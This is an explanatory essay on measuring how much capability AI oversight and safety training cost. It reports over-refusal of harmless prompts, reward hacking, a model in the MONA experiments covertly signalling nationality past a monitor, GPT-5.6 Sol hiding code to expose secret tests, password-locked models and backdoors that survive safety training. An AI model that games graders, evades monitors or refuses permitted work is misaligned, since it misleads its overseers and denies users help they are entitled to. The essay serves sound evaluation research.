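A model that declines to answer a question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, using 864 questions from two large opinion surveys. They asked 26 models to predict the views of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. An answer scored 1 if it matched the country's survey average and 0 if it was as far away as the scale allowed. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as gay rights and domestic violence.

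OLMo-32B is useful here because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last column is calculated from the published figures, with every refusal scored as 0.

| Stage of training | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy on those answered | Accuracy with refusals as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.379 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.543 |
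| Training on preferences | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.545 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.429 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled between the second row and the last. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points if we leave refusals out, but fell by 11.4 points if we count them as errors.

Excluding refusals can overstate a model's accuracy if it refuses the questions it finds hardest. Zahraei and colleagues checked this on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo by using only questions that it answered at every stage. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 for the raw model to 0.581 after training on preferences. On sensitive questions, the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer when refusing were closer to the surveys than the answers they gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). When the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing, the model gave the answer it had withheld.

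The evidence is limited because there were only 29 sensitive questions and agreeing with a survey is different from solving a problem. The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. The automatic judge also made mistakes. People who reread 500 of the responses it had labeled refusals decided that 136 contained a real answer, usually after a long disclaimer. Correcting for such errors cut one small model's excess refusals on sensitive questions from 20.5 points to 1.9.

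An invented example shows how to treat refusals when measuring capability cost. The baseline answers all 100 problems and solves 80. The constrained run declines 10 and solves 74 of the other 90.

- Counting refusals as errors gives 74% and a cost of 6 points.
- Dropping them gives 74/90 = 82% and a gain of 2 points.
- Getting the model to attempt the 10 problems would give between 74% and 84%, so the loss of ability lies between 6 points and a gain of 4.

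If further elicitation shows that the model can solve 5 of the 10, it has lost 1 point of ability and is withholding 5. Both matter to a user, who gets no answer either way, but a developer can probably fix the refusals much more easily. Refusals of harmful requests should not count towards the capability cost, because the training was meant to produce them.

Stock refusals to mathematics problems may also account for part of the loss in Huang and colleagues' safety experiment.

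### A procedure for equal elicitation

Published guidance for evaluators mostly concerns testing one model at a time. With a few additions it also works for comparing two.

1. Divide the tasks into a few for exploration, a tuning set, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until the end.
2. Give each model the same budget of set-ups and working hours, and write down what earlier users had already learned about the baseline.
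3. Search separately for each model, and keep only set-ups that preserve the oversight benefit.
4. Try each model's best set-up on the other model as well.
5. Fine-tune both models lightly on the same examples, and search again.
6. Score both once on the evaluation set, and publish every set-up tried.

The division of tasks into exploration, tuning and evaluation sets follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation. With 500 problems, that leaves about 125 for the final comparison, too few to detect a capability cost of a few points. Using separate prompts for the baseline and the constrained run makes the estimate less precise, because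 a prompt affects which problems a model solves. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a new prompt changed the outcome on 27–35% of the questions in one legal test, while the number of correct answers changed by only one. If the baseline and the constrained run disagree on 30% of problems, the standard error of the cost is 4.9 points on 125 problems and 2.7 on 400. The Network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than their share, so researchers measuring a small cost should tune on about 100 problems and keep the rest for evaluation.

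Elicitation for a model trained with an oversight method has to preserve the oversight benefit, a condition that ordinary elicitation guidance has no reason to include. If a legible prover were told to skip the explanation and think however it likes, it might recover most of its lost accuracy, but its solutions would no longer be legible, so the score would belong to a different point on the trade-off between accuracy and legibility. The people or models that check solutions should therefore also test the chosen set-up, to confirm that its solutions are still legible.

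Trying each set-up on the other model takes little extra work and shows when a search stopped too early. If the constrained run scores higher with the baseline's prompt than with its own "best" prompt, the search for the constrained run was not good enough.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that evaluators repair spurious failures even in the final test. These failures, such as refusals, formatting errors and bugs in the harness, have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. METR suggests letting real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard concept, stand if work on the tuning set didn't remove them. Some failures fall between the two because a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For these, METR suggests either repairing each case or treating what remains after tuning as real.

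METR allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That is cautious when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but in a comparison it would favor whichever model refused more. In the example with 100 problems, the constrained run would get 84%, more than the baseline. It is better to fix the cause of the failure and run the task again, with the same rules for both models and a reviewer who doesn't know which model is which. METR also warned that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

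Light fine-tuning gives a rough upper bound on what each model can do with modest effort. A few dozen examples can teach a model the expected format and discourage needless refusals. With thousands of worked solutions, it would learn new mathematics, and the test would no longer measure the ability it had after its original training. As with prompts, researchers should check whether the constrained run is still easy to oversee afterwards. If fine-tuning removes both the accuracy gap and the legibility, the method had suppressed ability rather than destroyed it, which a developer may still find useful to know.

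Researchers can test an elicitation procedure on a model whose ability they already know. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt includes a password, and METR suggests a similar check. To measure a capability cost, researchers could train a copy of the baseline model this way and run the planned procedure on it without the password. If the procedure recovers only half of the known score, it could also miss a lot of ability in the constrained run.

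### Whether users elicit this hard

Most people type a question and read the reply, without sampling 9,600 answers to find a good opening, so one can argue that the lightly prompted score is what matters. This is partly supported by the International Network's guidance that tests should reflect the conditions of real use where practical. OpenAI made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3, that tests should use the settings its customers get.

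But developers do much of the elicitation that users need before anyone uses the model, by writing the default instructions, building the harness and setting the reasoning effort. Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, describe tuning the prompt for each model as common industry practice. A fair "light" test would therefore use each model's likely default settings and a sample of real users' questions, rather than the first prompt a researcher writes.

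Light and thorough elicitation can also give different answers, and the difference is useful. These figures are invented:

| | Light prompting: baseline, constrained run | Cost | Thorough elicitation: baseline, constrained run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 74%, 64% | 10 | 78%, 75% | 3 |
| Method B | 70%, 70% | 0 | 85%, 78% | 7 |

With method A, a developer could recover much of the lost accuracy for everyone by shipping better default instructions. With method B, casual users would notice no difference, but skilled users and companies that build products on the model would find it less capable than a competitor's once they worked hard to get the most out of it.

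## Which tasks are tested and how they are scored

Even with equal elicitation, a capability cost describes only the tasks in the test. A method may lower accuracy on long proofs and leave arithmetic untouched, so any single figure is an average over a particular mixture of tasks. If tasks of type k make up a share w_k of the test, and the method lowers accuracy on them by c_k points, the measured cost is

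$$C = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

The losses c_k depend on the two models, while the benchmark's builder sets the weights w_k, perhaps without a particular user in mind.

### Reweighting the mix

Suppose a method costs nothing on 90% of tasks and 20 points on the hardest 10%. The average falls by 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, which many developers would accept. The same two models give very different figures on other mixes (the users are invented):

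| Share of hard tasks | Who might have this mix | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A shop's customer-service chatbot | 0.2 points |
| 10% | The original benchmark | 2 points |
| 30% | A coding assistant | 6 points |
| 70% | A research group | 14 points |

A small share of hard tasks also makes the loss difficult to detect. Suppose the benchmark has 500 problems, and the two systems get different results on 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The standard error of the average loss is about 1.2 points, so a 2-point loss could be due to chance. With 500 hard problems, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and a 20-point loss would be obvious. Researchers should include many more hard problems than a typical user would bring, measure the loss on each type separately, and apply the weights afterwards.

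### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Both systems then score close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. Suppose a method halves a model's odds of solving any problem, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Baseline's accuracy | Constrained run's accuracy | Measured cost |
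|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The effect on the odds is the same in every row, but the measured loss ranges from half a point to nearly 17 points. Tests that are far too hard or far too easy both hide the loss. In the top row, a few mistakes in the answer key could obscure the 1-point loss. Researchers could compare odds instead of points, but near 0% or 100% the odds depend on a handful of problems, so it is safer to choose tasks that the baseline solves perhaps 30% to 70% of the time.

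Easy problems can also hide a cost because their best solutions are often short and clear anyway, so a requirement to write clearly rules out little. The grade-school mathematics in the prover–verifier experiments is an example.

Easy tests can also exaggerate the benefit of oversight. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, the study of small models in reinforcement learning, compared logic puzzles of three sizes and found that reasoning became harder to monitor as the puzzles grew. Models were also easier to monitor on college science questions than on graduate-level ones. The researchers suggest that a model can work out an easy answer in its written reasoning, but may rely on a hint in a hard question without mentioning it. A method tested only on easy tasks may therefore seem to reduce capability less and help oversight more than it would on hard ones.

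### Tasks with known answers

Most of the training described so far requires knowing which solutions are right, so researchers use problems with an answer key, such as mathematics exercises or code with tests. But people want oversight methods mainly for work that has no key, such as judging a research plan or reviewing a large change to a program. Problems with keys usually have one short answer, and somebody has already solved them, so a solution that people can follow must exist.

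Testing on exercises with answer keys could bias the measured cost in either direction. On work without a key, the best solutions may be hard for people to follow, in which case a method that requires clarity would lose more performance than it does on exercises. On the other hand, training for correctness works best where a program can check the answer. The baseline may have a large lead on exercises because it was trained on them with a perfect grader, and a smaller lead on work where nobody can provide such a reward.

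Researchers can test part of this by choosing problems whose correct answers experts can establish given a lot of time. They use those answers only to score the systems' final accuracy, so both systems train without an answer key, as they would in real use.

### Safety training in different languages

An oversight method can also reduce performance more for some groups of users than for others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether safety training reduces helpfulness by the same amount in every language. The study shows how to separate the effect of safety training from a gap that existed before it. For example, a model may answer worse in Thai than in English because it saw less Thai text in pretraining.

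The researchers therefore compared each safety-trained model with an altered copy of itself in the same language. They made the copy by estimating a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and removing it from the weights. The copy rarely refuses but keeps most of its other abilities. Both versions were trained on the same limited amount of Thai text, so weakness in Thai largely cancels out in the comparison. An AI judge read both answers and picked the more helpful one. The "safety cost" for a language is how often the judge preferred the altered copy. To compare languages, the researchers subtracted the English figure from each language's figure.

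The main test used 300 harmless prompts per language that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. These are the prompts on which safety training is most likely to interfere. The averages for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai were:

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
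| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use languages other than English "consistently" bear a higher cost, but their results show this clearly for only two of the four models. For Qwen3, the cost is higher in English. They attribute this to safety training working less well in other languages, but in their figures the reduction in unsafe answers is within 3 points of the reduction in English for four of the five languages.

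The word "cost" can also mislead here, because the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version of Gemma-3 in every language. The measure is a win rate, so 50% means that the judge had no overall preference, and the 19-point difference means that its preference for the safety-trained version was weaker outside English. The judge may have preferred that version because removing the refusal direction damaged the copy it was compared with. On ordinary multilingual tests, the altered copy scored 2.5 points lower than the original in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in other languages. A damaged baseline makes safety training look less harmful to capability. Since the damage was greater outside English, it probably didn't create the gap between languages and may have hidden some of it.

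To check their method, the researchers also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy, the placebo arm, got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The capability loss was larger in English (57.9%) than in four other languages (41.6% on average), as it was for the larger Qwen3. This supports the method only for the Qwen3 family. It doesn't confirm the opposite result for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

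The language gap depends heavily on the prompts. In the main results, which use harmless prompts that look dangerous, it was 19.3 points for Gemma-3 and 10.9 for Qwen2.5. On 300 ordinary instructions, where safety training should have little effect, it was 6.2 and −0.1. If 5% of a developer's real prompts look dangerous but are harmless and the rest are ordinary, the gap is about 6.9 points for Gemma-3 and 0.5 for Qwen2.5. The main results alone would therefore lead the developer to expect a problem with both models, but testing only ordinary prompts would miss the few on which Qwen2.5 still has a gap.

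### Different models and different training data

The benefit of oversight also varies with the tasks and the model's training data. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* measures this by adding a hint to a question and asking a monitor to judge from the model's reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches times the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

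Two small models went through ordinary reinforcement learning on different mixtures of data. Their highest monitorability scores were:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Instruction following alone | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four mixed together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| The first three, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

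Compared with training on the mixture of mathematics, code and science, training on instruction following alone gave better monitorability in one model and worse in the other. The models in the bottom row are not quite comparable with the others because they trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. Training can also affect monitorability in domains it didn't cover. Training on science problems made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor on code and slightly harder to monitor on science.

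The difficulty of the training problems also affected monitorability. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average monitorability reached 0.39 after training on easy mathematics and 0.21 after hard mathematics. Capability also improved less after hard mathematics, and the researchers think the model solved too few of the hard problems to learn much.

These models had no oversight method, so the study doesn't measure a method's cost. It does show that a trade-off curve drawn from mathematics may not hold for code, because both accuracy and monitorability can change. Researchers who measure accuracy on one set of tasks and monitorability on another can describe a combination that no user would experience. They should measure both on the same tasks and draw a separate curve for each domain.

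### When the baseline exploits the grader

Choosing representative tasks isn't enough if the scoring rewards the wrong thing. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. If T is the share of tasks that a model really solves and H is the share it passes by exploiting the grader, its score is T + H, and

$$\text{measured cost} = (T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{constrained}}) + (H_{\text{baseline}} - H_{\text{constrained}})$$

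Suppose the baseline scores 80%, including 15 points from exploits, and the constrained run scores 70%, including 1 point from exploits. The baseline really solves 65% of the tasks and the constrained run 69%, so the method has raised ability by 4 points. The total score still fell by 10 points because the method prevented 14 points' worth of cheating.

The error can also hide a loss of capability. A model trained to convince a verifier may learn to fool it, and if researchers use the same verifier to score the final test, the constrained run gets credit for wrong answers. Researchers should therefore score the final test with a grader that neither system trained against.

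Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared observed and true performance in three small environments at Google DeepMind. Because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with later rewards, a model can learn to use one step to make a later one easier to cheat on. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that incentive. It rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

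$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer must judge whether the action looks sensible without seeing how it turns out. The comparison was well matched because both kinds of training used the same feedback.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing those tests. Another copy of the model graded the tests on validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all expect the same output, followed by code that did little more than pass them. This model earned a higher observed reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests that it hadn't seen.

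In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. In the data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality covertly through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

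The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that DeepMind released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer cheated in none and did the intended task in 99.9%.

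| Environment | Apparent cost of MONA | Cost by a better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and code | Lower reward | Negative: its code does better on separate tests |
| Loan decisions | Up to 30 points of accuracy | About zero, if models may not use nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | About 1.0 boxes per episode against 1.9 | Negative: 92 points more episodes done as intended |

The 30 points in the second row are the difference between the 100% accuracy possible with nationality and the roughly 70% possible without it. The 1.9 in the third row rests on the assumption that each cheating episode scores two boxes.

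These environments were designed to reward cheating, so they don't show how much of a typical capability cost comes from the model no longer cheating. In the programming experiment, the researchers also made the starting model artificially weak, to leave room for improvement in training, by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

MONA can still reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it would find the best strategy if the overseer's estimates were perfect, but real overseers can't recognise every good idea. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who shared their opinion would have trained the program not to play it. None of the three environments contains a strategy that is both good and incomprehensible to the overseer, so none could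 reveal this problem. The researchers expect some loss of performance and do not recommend MONA for current systems.

Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. The best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the failure to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much capability would be lost after a full run.

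### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Grader exploitation also affects tests of frontier models. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a person, and the test has more than 100 coding tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts to cheat:

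| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

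Every rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated introduces a bias. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

Suppose a developer trains a version of such a model that never cheats and has a time horizon of 20 hours (an invented figure). Measured against a baseline of 11.3 hours, the training has increased capability by 77%. Against 71 hours, it has reduced capability by 72%, and against 270 hours, by more than 90%. The scoring rule can therefore determine whether the training appears to increase or reduce capability.

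As with refusals, the best remedy is to close the loophole and run both models on the task again. METR notes that the wording of the prompt and the task can also affect how often a model cheats, so both models should get the same wording. If some loopholes remain, researchers should report the capability cost under all three rules. They also need to search equally hard for cheating in both models. If an oversight method taught a model to hide its cheating, exploits that would otherwise have been detected would be scored as successes, and the method's capability cost would look smaller than it is.

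### What to fix before seeing the results

Someone with the results in hand can nearly always find a mix of tasks or a scoring rule that gives the preferred answer. Researchers should therefore write down several choices before they run the final test:

- the types of task, where they come from, and the weight of each in the main figure
- the languages and domains that will get separate results
- the rule for sorting tasks by difficulty
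- the score for refusals, timeouts, badly formatted answers and cheating
- the final grader, and how people will check a sample of its decisions

Researchers should rate a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it or by other models' results, not by the results of the two systems under test. Suppose the baseline and the constrained system are identical, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving any problem. If researchers define "hard" problems as those the baseline failed, the baseline scores 0% on them and the constrained system scores 50%, so the oversight method seems to produce a 50-point gain. If they keep only the problems the baseline solved, the method seems to lower the score by 50 points.

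A choice fixed in advance can still be a bad one. If researchers discover during the test that a grader accepts nonsense, they should correct the grader, rescore both models, and publish the results under both the original and corrected rules.

### The developer's own customers

A developer may reply that only its own customers' mix of tasks matters. If 99% of their questions are easy, the method in the first example lowers the average score by 0.2 points, and a 20-point loss on research mathematics is irrelevant. This is a good reason to use real requests when choosing the weights, and a fair objection to researchers who test only the hardest problems and present the result as the loss for all users.

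However, a small share of requests can account for most of the value. Suppose 10% of requests are hard and each is worth 20 times as much to the customer as an easy one. Hard requests then account for 2 / 2.9 = 69% of the value, and the value-weighted loss is 13.8 points instead of 2. A company that sells access to other businesses may also have one customer whose requests are nearly all hard, and that customer will notice a loss that barely affects the average.

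Customer records are also a poor guide to future use. Customers tend to stop giving a model tasks it does badly, so the records contain fewer hard tasks than customers would like to give it. When a better model is released, customers try harder tasks, and the weights shift towards the tasks where the method reduces capability most.

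## From small models to frontier models

Many experiments on capability cost use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train them more than once. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which studies the abilities models lose when trained on human preferences, used a 3-billion-parameter model partly because it needs less compute than a 7-billion-parameter one. But developers want to know how much capability a method will take away from a far larger model. That loss could stay the same, shrink or grow with model size, and in the best-known case, small models lost capability and larger ones gained it.

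### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Askell and colleagues found that their long prompt hurt small models on Python problems but helped the two largest. They tested seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. On Lambada, the prompt caused a small loss in performance that had no clear relationship with model size. The effect of size therefore depended on the task, even within one study of one method. They also warned that alignment methods stronger than a prompt might still reduce capability.

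Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, tried a stronger method, known as RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. A second model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the assistant for replies that the second model scored highly. RLHF aims to make a model helpful and harmless, not to make its work easier to check, so the paper provides only indirect evidence about oversight methods.

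Bai and colleagues compared each model with its raw version on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text prediction. Small models did worse than their raw versions. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better when they saw only the question, and about equally well when the prompt included worked examples. Programming results followed the same pattern, although the feedback contained hardly any code. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, puts the boundary between loss and gain at about 10 billion parameters. Anthropic's earlier series had no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so if Bai and colleagues used the same sizes, the boundary could be anywhere in that range.

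Part of the gain probably came from a weak baseline. With worked examples, which show a raw model what the task is, the large models' advantage from RLHF disappeared. On programming, the researchers searched ten combinations of sampling settings for both the raw and RLHF versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, and the RLHF version still won. But a raw code model with a good prompt did slightly better than the RLHF version. Compared with that baseline, RLHF slightly reduced capability even at the largest size.

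The losses in small models may also be exaggerated. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may have suited large models better, because the workers' feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Listing the answer options in their multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The paper leaves the 3-billion-parameter code model out of the programming results because its training was unstable, so those results lack a size close to the boundary.

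Forgetting is a plausible explanation for what remains. Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models lose fewer old skills when they learn new ones, and expect this to explain part of their result. They also trained models to predict human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied the weight on harmlessness. Raising that weight tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

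A developer who had studied only the small models would have expected RLHF to damage a large one, and Bai and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. But some capability losses persist above 13 billion parameters. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with one-line refusals, the loss in reasoning was smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion but still exceeded 20 points.

### A part that shrinks and a part that doesn't

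Young gives a theoretical reason why some costs shrink as models grow and others don't. In Young's geometry, the tax rate τ measures how much of the safety direction lies in the space that the capability directions span, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Directions can overlap because the skills themselves are related. Young's example is persuasive and manipulative writing, which both require a model of the reader's beliefs. This overlap comes from the data and the task, so it remains in a model of any size. Directions for unrelated concepts can also overlap, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and their directions can't all be at right angles. A wider model, with a longer list of numbers at each layer, has more room to separate them.

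If the unrelated directions point at random, the tax rate is approximately

$$\tau(d) \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

where d is the model's width, m′ is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety, and τ₀ is the part that comes from related skills. For an invented example, let τ₀ be 0.04:

| Width, d | τ with 100 unrelated capabilities at every width | τ when unrelated capabilities number a tenth of the width |
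|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 16,000 | 0.046 | 0.14 |

In the middle column, the tax rate falls towards 0.04. In the right-hand column, the number of capabilities grows in proportion to width, so the extra room fills up and the tax rate doesn't fall. Young shows that the second part of the tax still disappears if the number of capabilities grows slowly enough with width. Developers train larger models on more kinds of work, so proportional growth is plausible, but there is no agreed way to count capabilities.

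Width also grows much more slowly than parameter count. In Anthropic's series, the number of layers grew in proportion to the width, so a 4,000-fold increase in parameters, from 13 million to 52 billion, came with only a 16-fold increase in width, from 512 to 8,192. If the number of capabilities stayed fixed, Young's formula would predict that the accidental part of the tax also falls only 16-fold.

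The theory doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' results very well. Accidental overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so a push towards safety should improve some unrelated skills and damage others, and the average change over many tests should be close to zero. But the small models got worse on average. The theory also predicts that the accidental part disappears as width increases, leaving the total tax rate at a floor, τ₀, which by itself would not turn a loss into a gain. Forgetting and better instruction-following fit the results more easily.

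Young proposes estimating the safety direction and each capability's direction in models of several widths, then plotting each task's tax rate against width. If the rate keeps falling, the overlap is probably accidental, and developers can reduce it by building larger models. If it levels off, the overlap probably comes from related skills, and developers would have to change what they train for.

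The test would be hard to run on tasks with little overlap. For one unrelated capability, the expected rate is 1/d, or 0.00025 at a width of 4,000, and errors in estimating the directions could easily be larger than that. A rate that is still falling in the largest model might level off later. Young notes that real models learn structured representations rather than random ones, so the 1/d rate may be wrong even if the division into two parts is right.

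### Canale's exponents

Canale's paper, an independent author's preprint, asks a related question: how quickly does the effort of correcting a model grow with its size? For each risk, Canale defines the alignment burden as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The resource can be the number of failures to correct, the training effort or the capability lost. Canale models the burden as a power law,

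$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where N is the model's size and a and α are constants. If a developer's total compute grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that the correction takes a shrinking share of it, and an α above 1 means that the share grows.

The main experiment used seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule in advance. Each model received a small add-on to its weights, trained with the same recipe at every size until the model met the target at two checkpoints in a row. The model's accuracy on MMLU also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. The backdoor test used five chat versions with up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

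| Risk | Target | Exponent for training compute | Joint interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stating risky preferences, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
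| Backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | Could not be estimated | | Undetermined |

With an exponent of 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much corrective training. When the person training the model did not know the backdoor's trigger, 4,096 safety examples failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes.

These exponents measure training effort rather than capability cost, because the 2-point limit kept the loss of general knowledge small by design. However, the smallest model lost accuracy during training, and it met the target within the limit in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky preferences. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that alignment training harms small models more.

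The result for false answers is also weaker than the table suggests. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, close to the 10% target, so the large models had little left to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, up from 0.09 for the original target read in the same way, and the verdict became undetermined.

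Canale's more general argument is that fits on small models underestimate the exponent at large sizes. Suppose the total effort is a sum of power laws, one for each kind of failure. The slow-growing kinds can dominate in small models, but the fastest-growing kind eventually takes over. In an invented case, let the effort be 9N^0.5 + N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters, and let a researcher fit a single power law to the results at 1 and 10 billion:

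| Size (billions) | Actual effort | Effort predicted from the two smallest models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 44 | 44 |
| 100 | 341 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 4,266 | 870 |

Between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the actual exponent is 1.10, so corrections take a growing share of the budget. The researcher would estimate an exponent of 0.65 and wrongly conclude that the share is shrinking.

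The Qwen results show some signs of this. For risky preferences, the exponent over all sizes is 0.48, but a curved fit puts it at 0.99 in the 72-billion-parameter model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. For false answers, the exponent rises from −0.05 over all sizes to 1.15 in the curved fit, with a much wider interval. Canale did not preregister these curved estimates. The argument also assumes that every kind of failure follows a power law with a positive amount of effort. If some kinds of failure level off or disappear in larger models, extrapolating from small models can overestimate the effort, as it overestimated the damage from RLHF. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

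### A method that starts far behind

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have a very high capability cost from the start. In an ordinary transformer, the usual design for a language model, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so each internal unit connects to thousands of others and its function is hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand non-zero in the sparsest models. They aimed to make the model's internal workings easier to check, rather than its answers.

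The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could do the task with all the others frozen at their average values. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with the same training loss. The researchers could explain the whole of one circuit, which had 12 units and 9 connections.

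The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. If compute for frontier models keeps growing five-fold a year, needing 100 times as much for training would mean a delay of nearly three years, and needing 1,000 times as much would mean a delay of more than four. Every answer would also take more compute.

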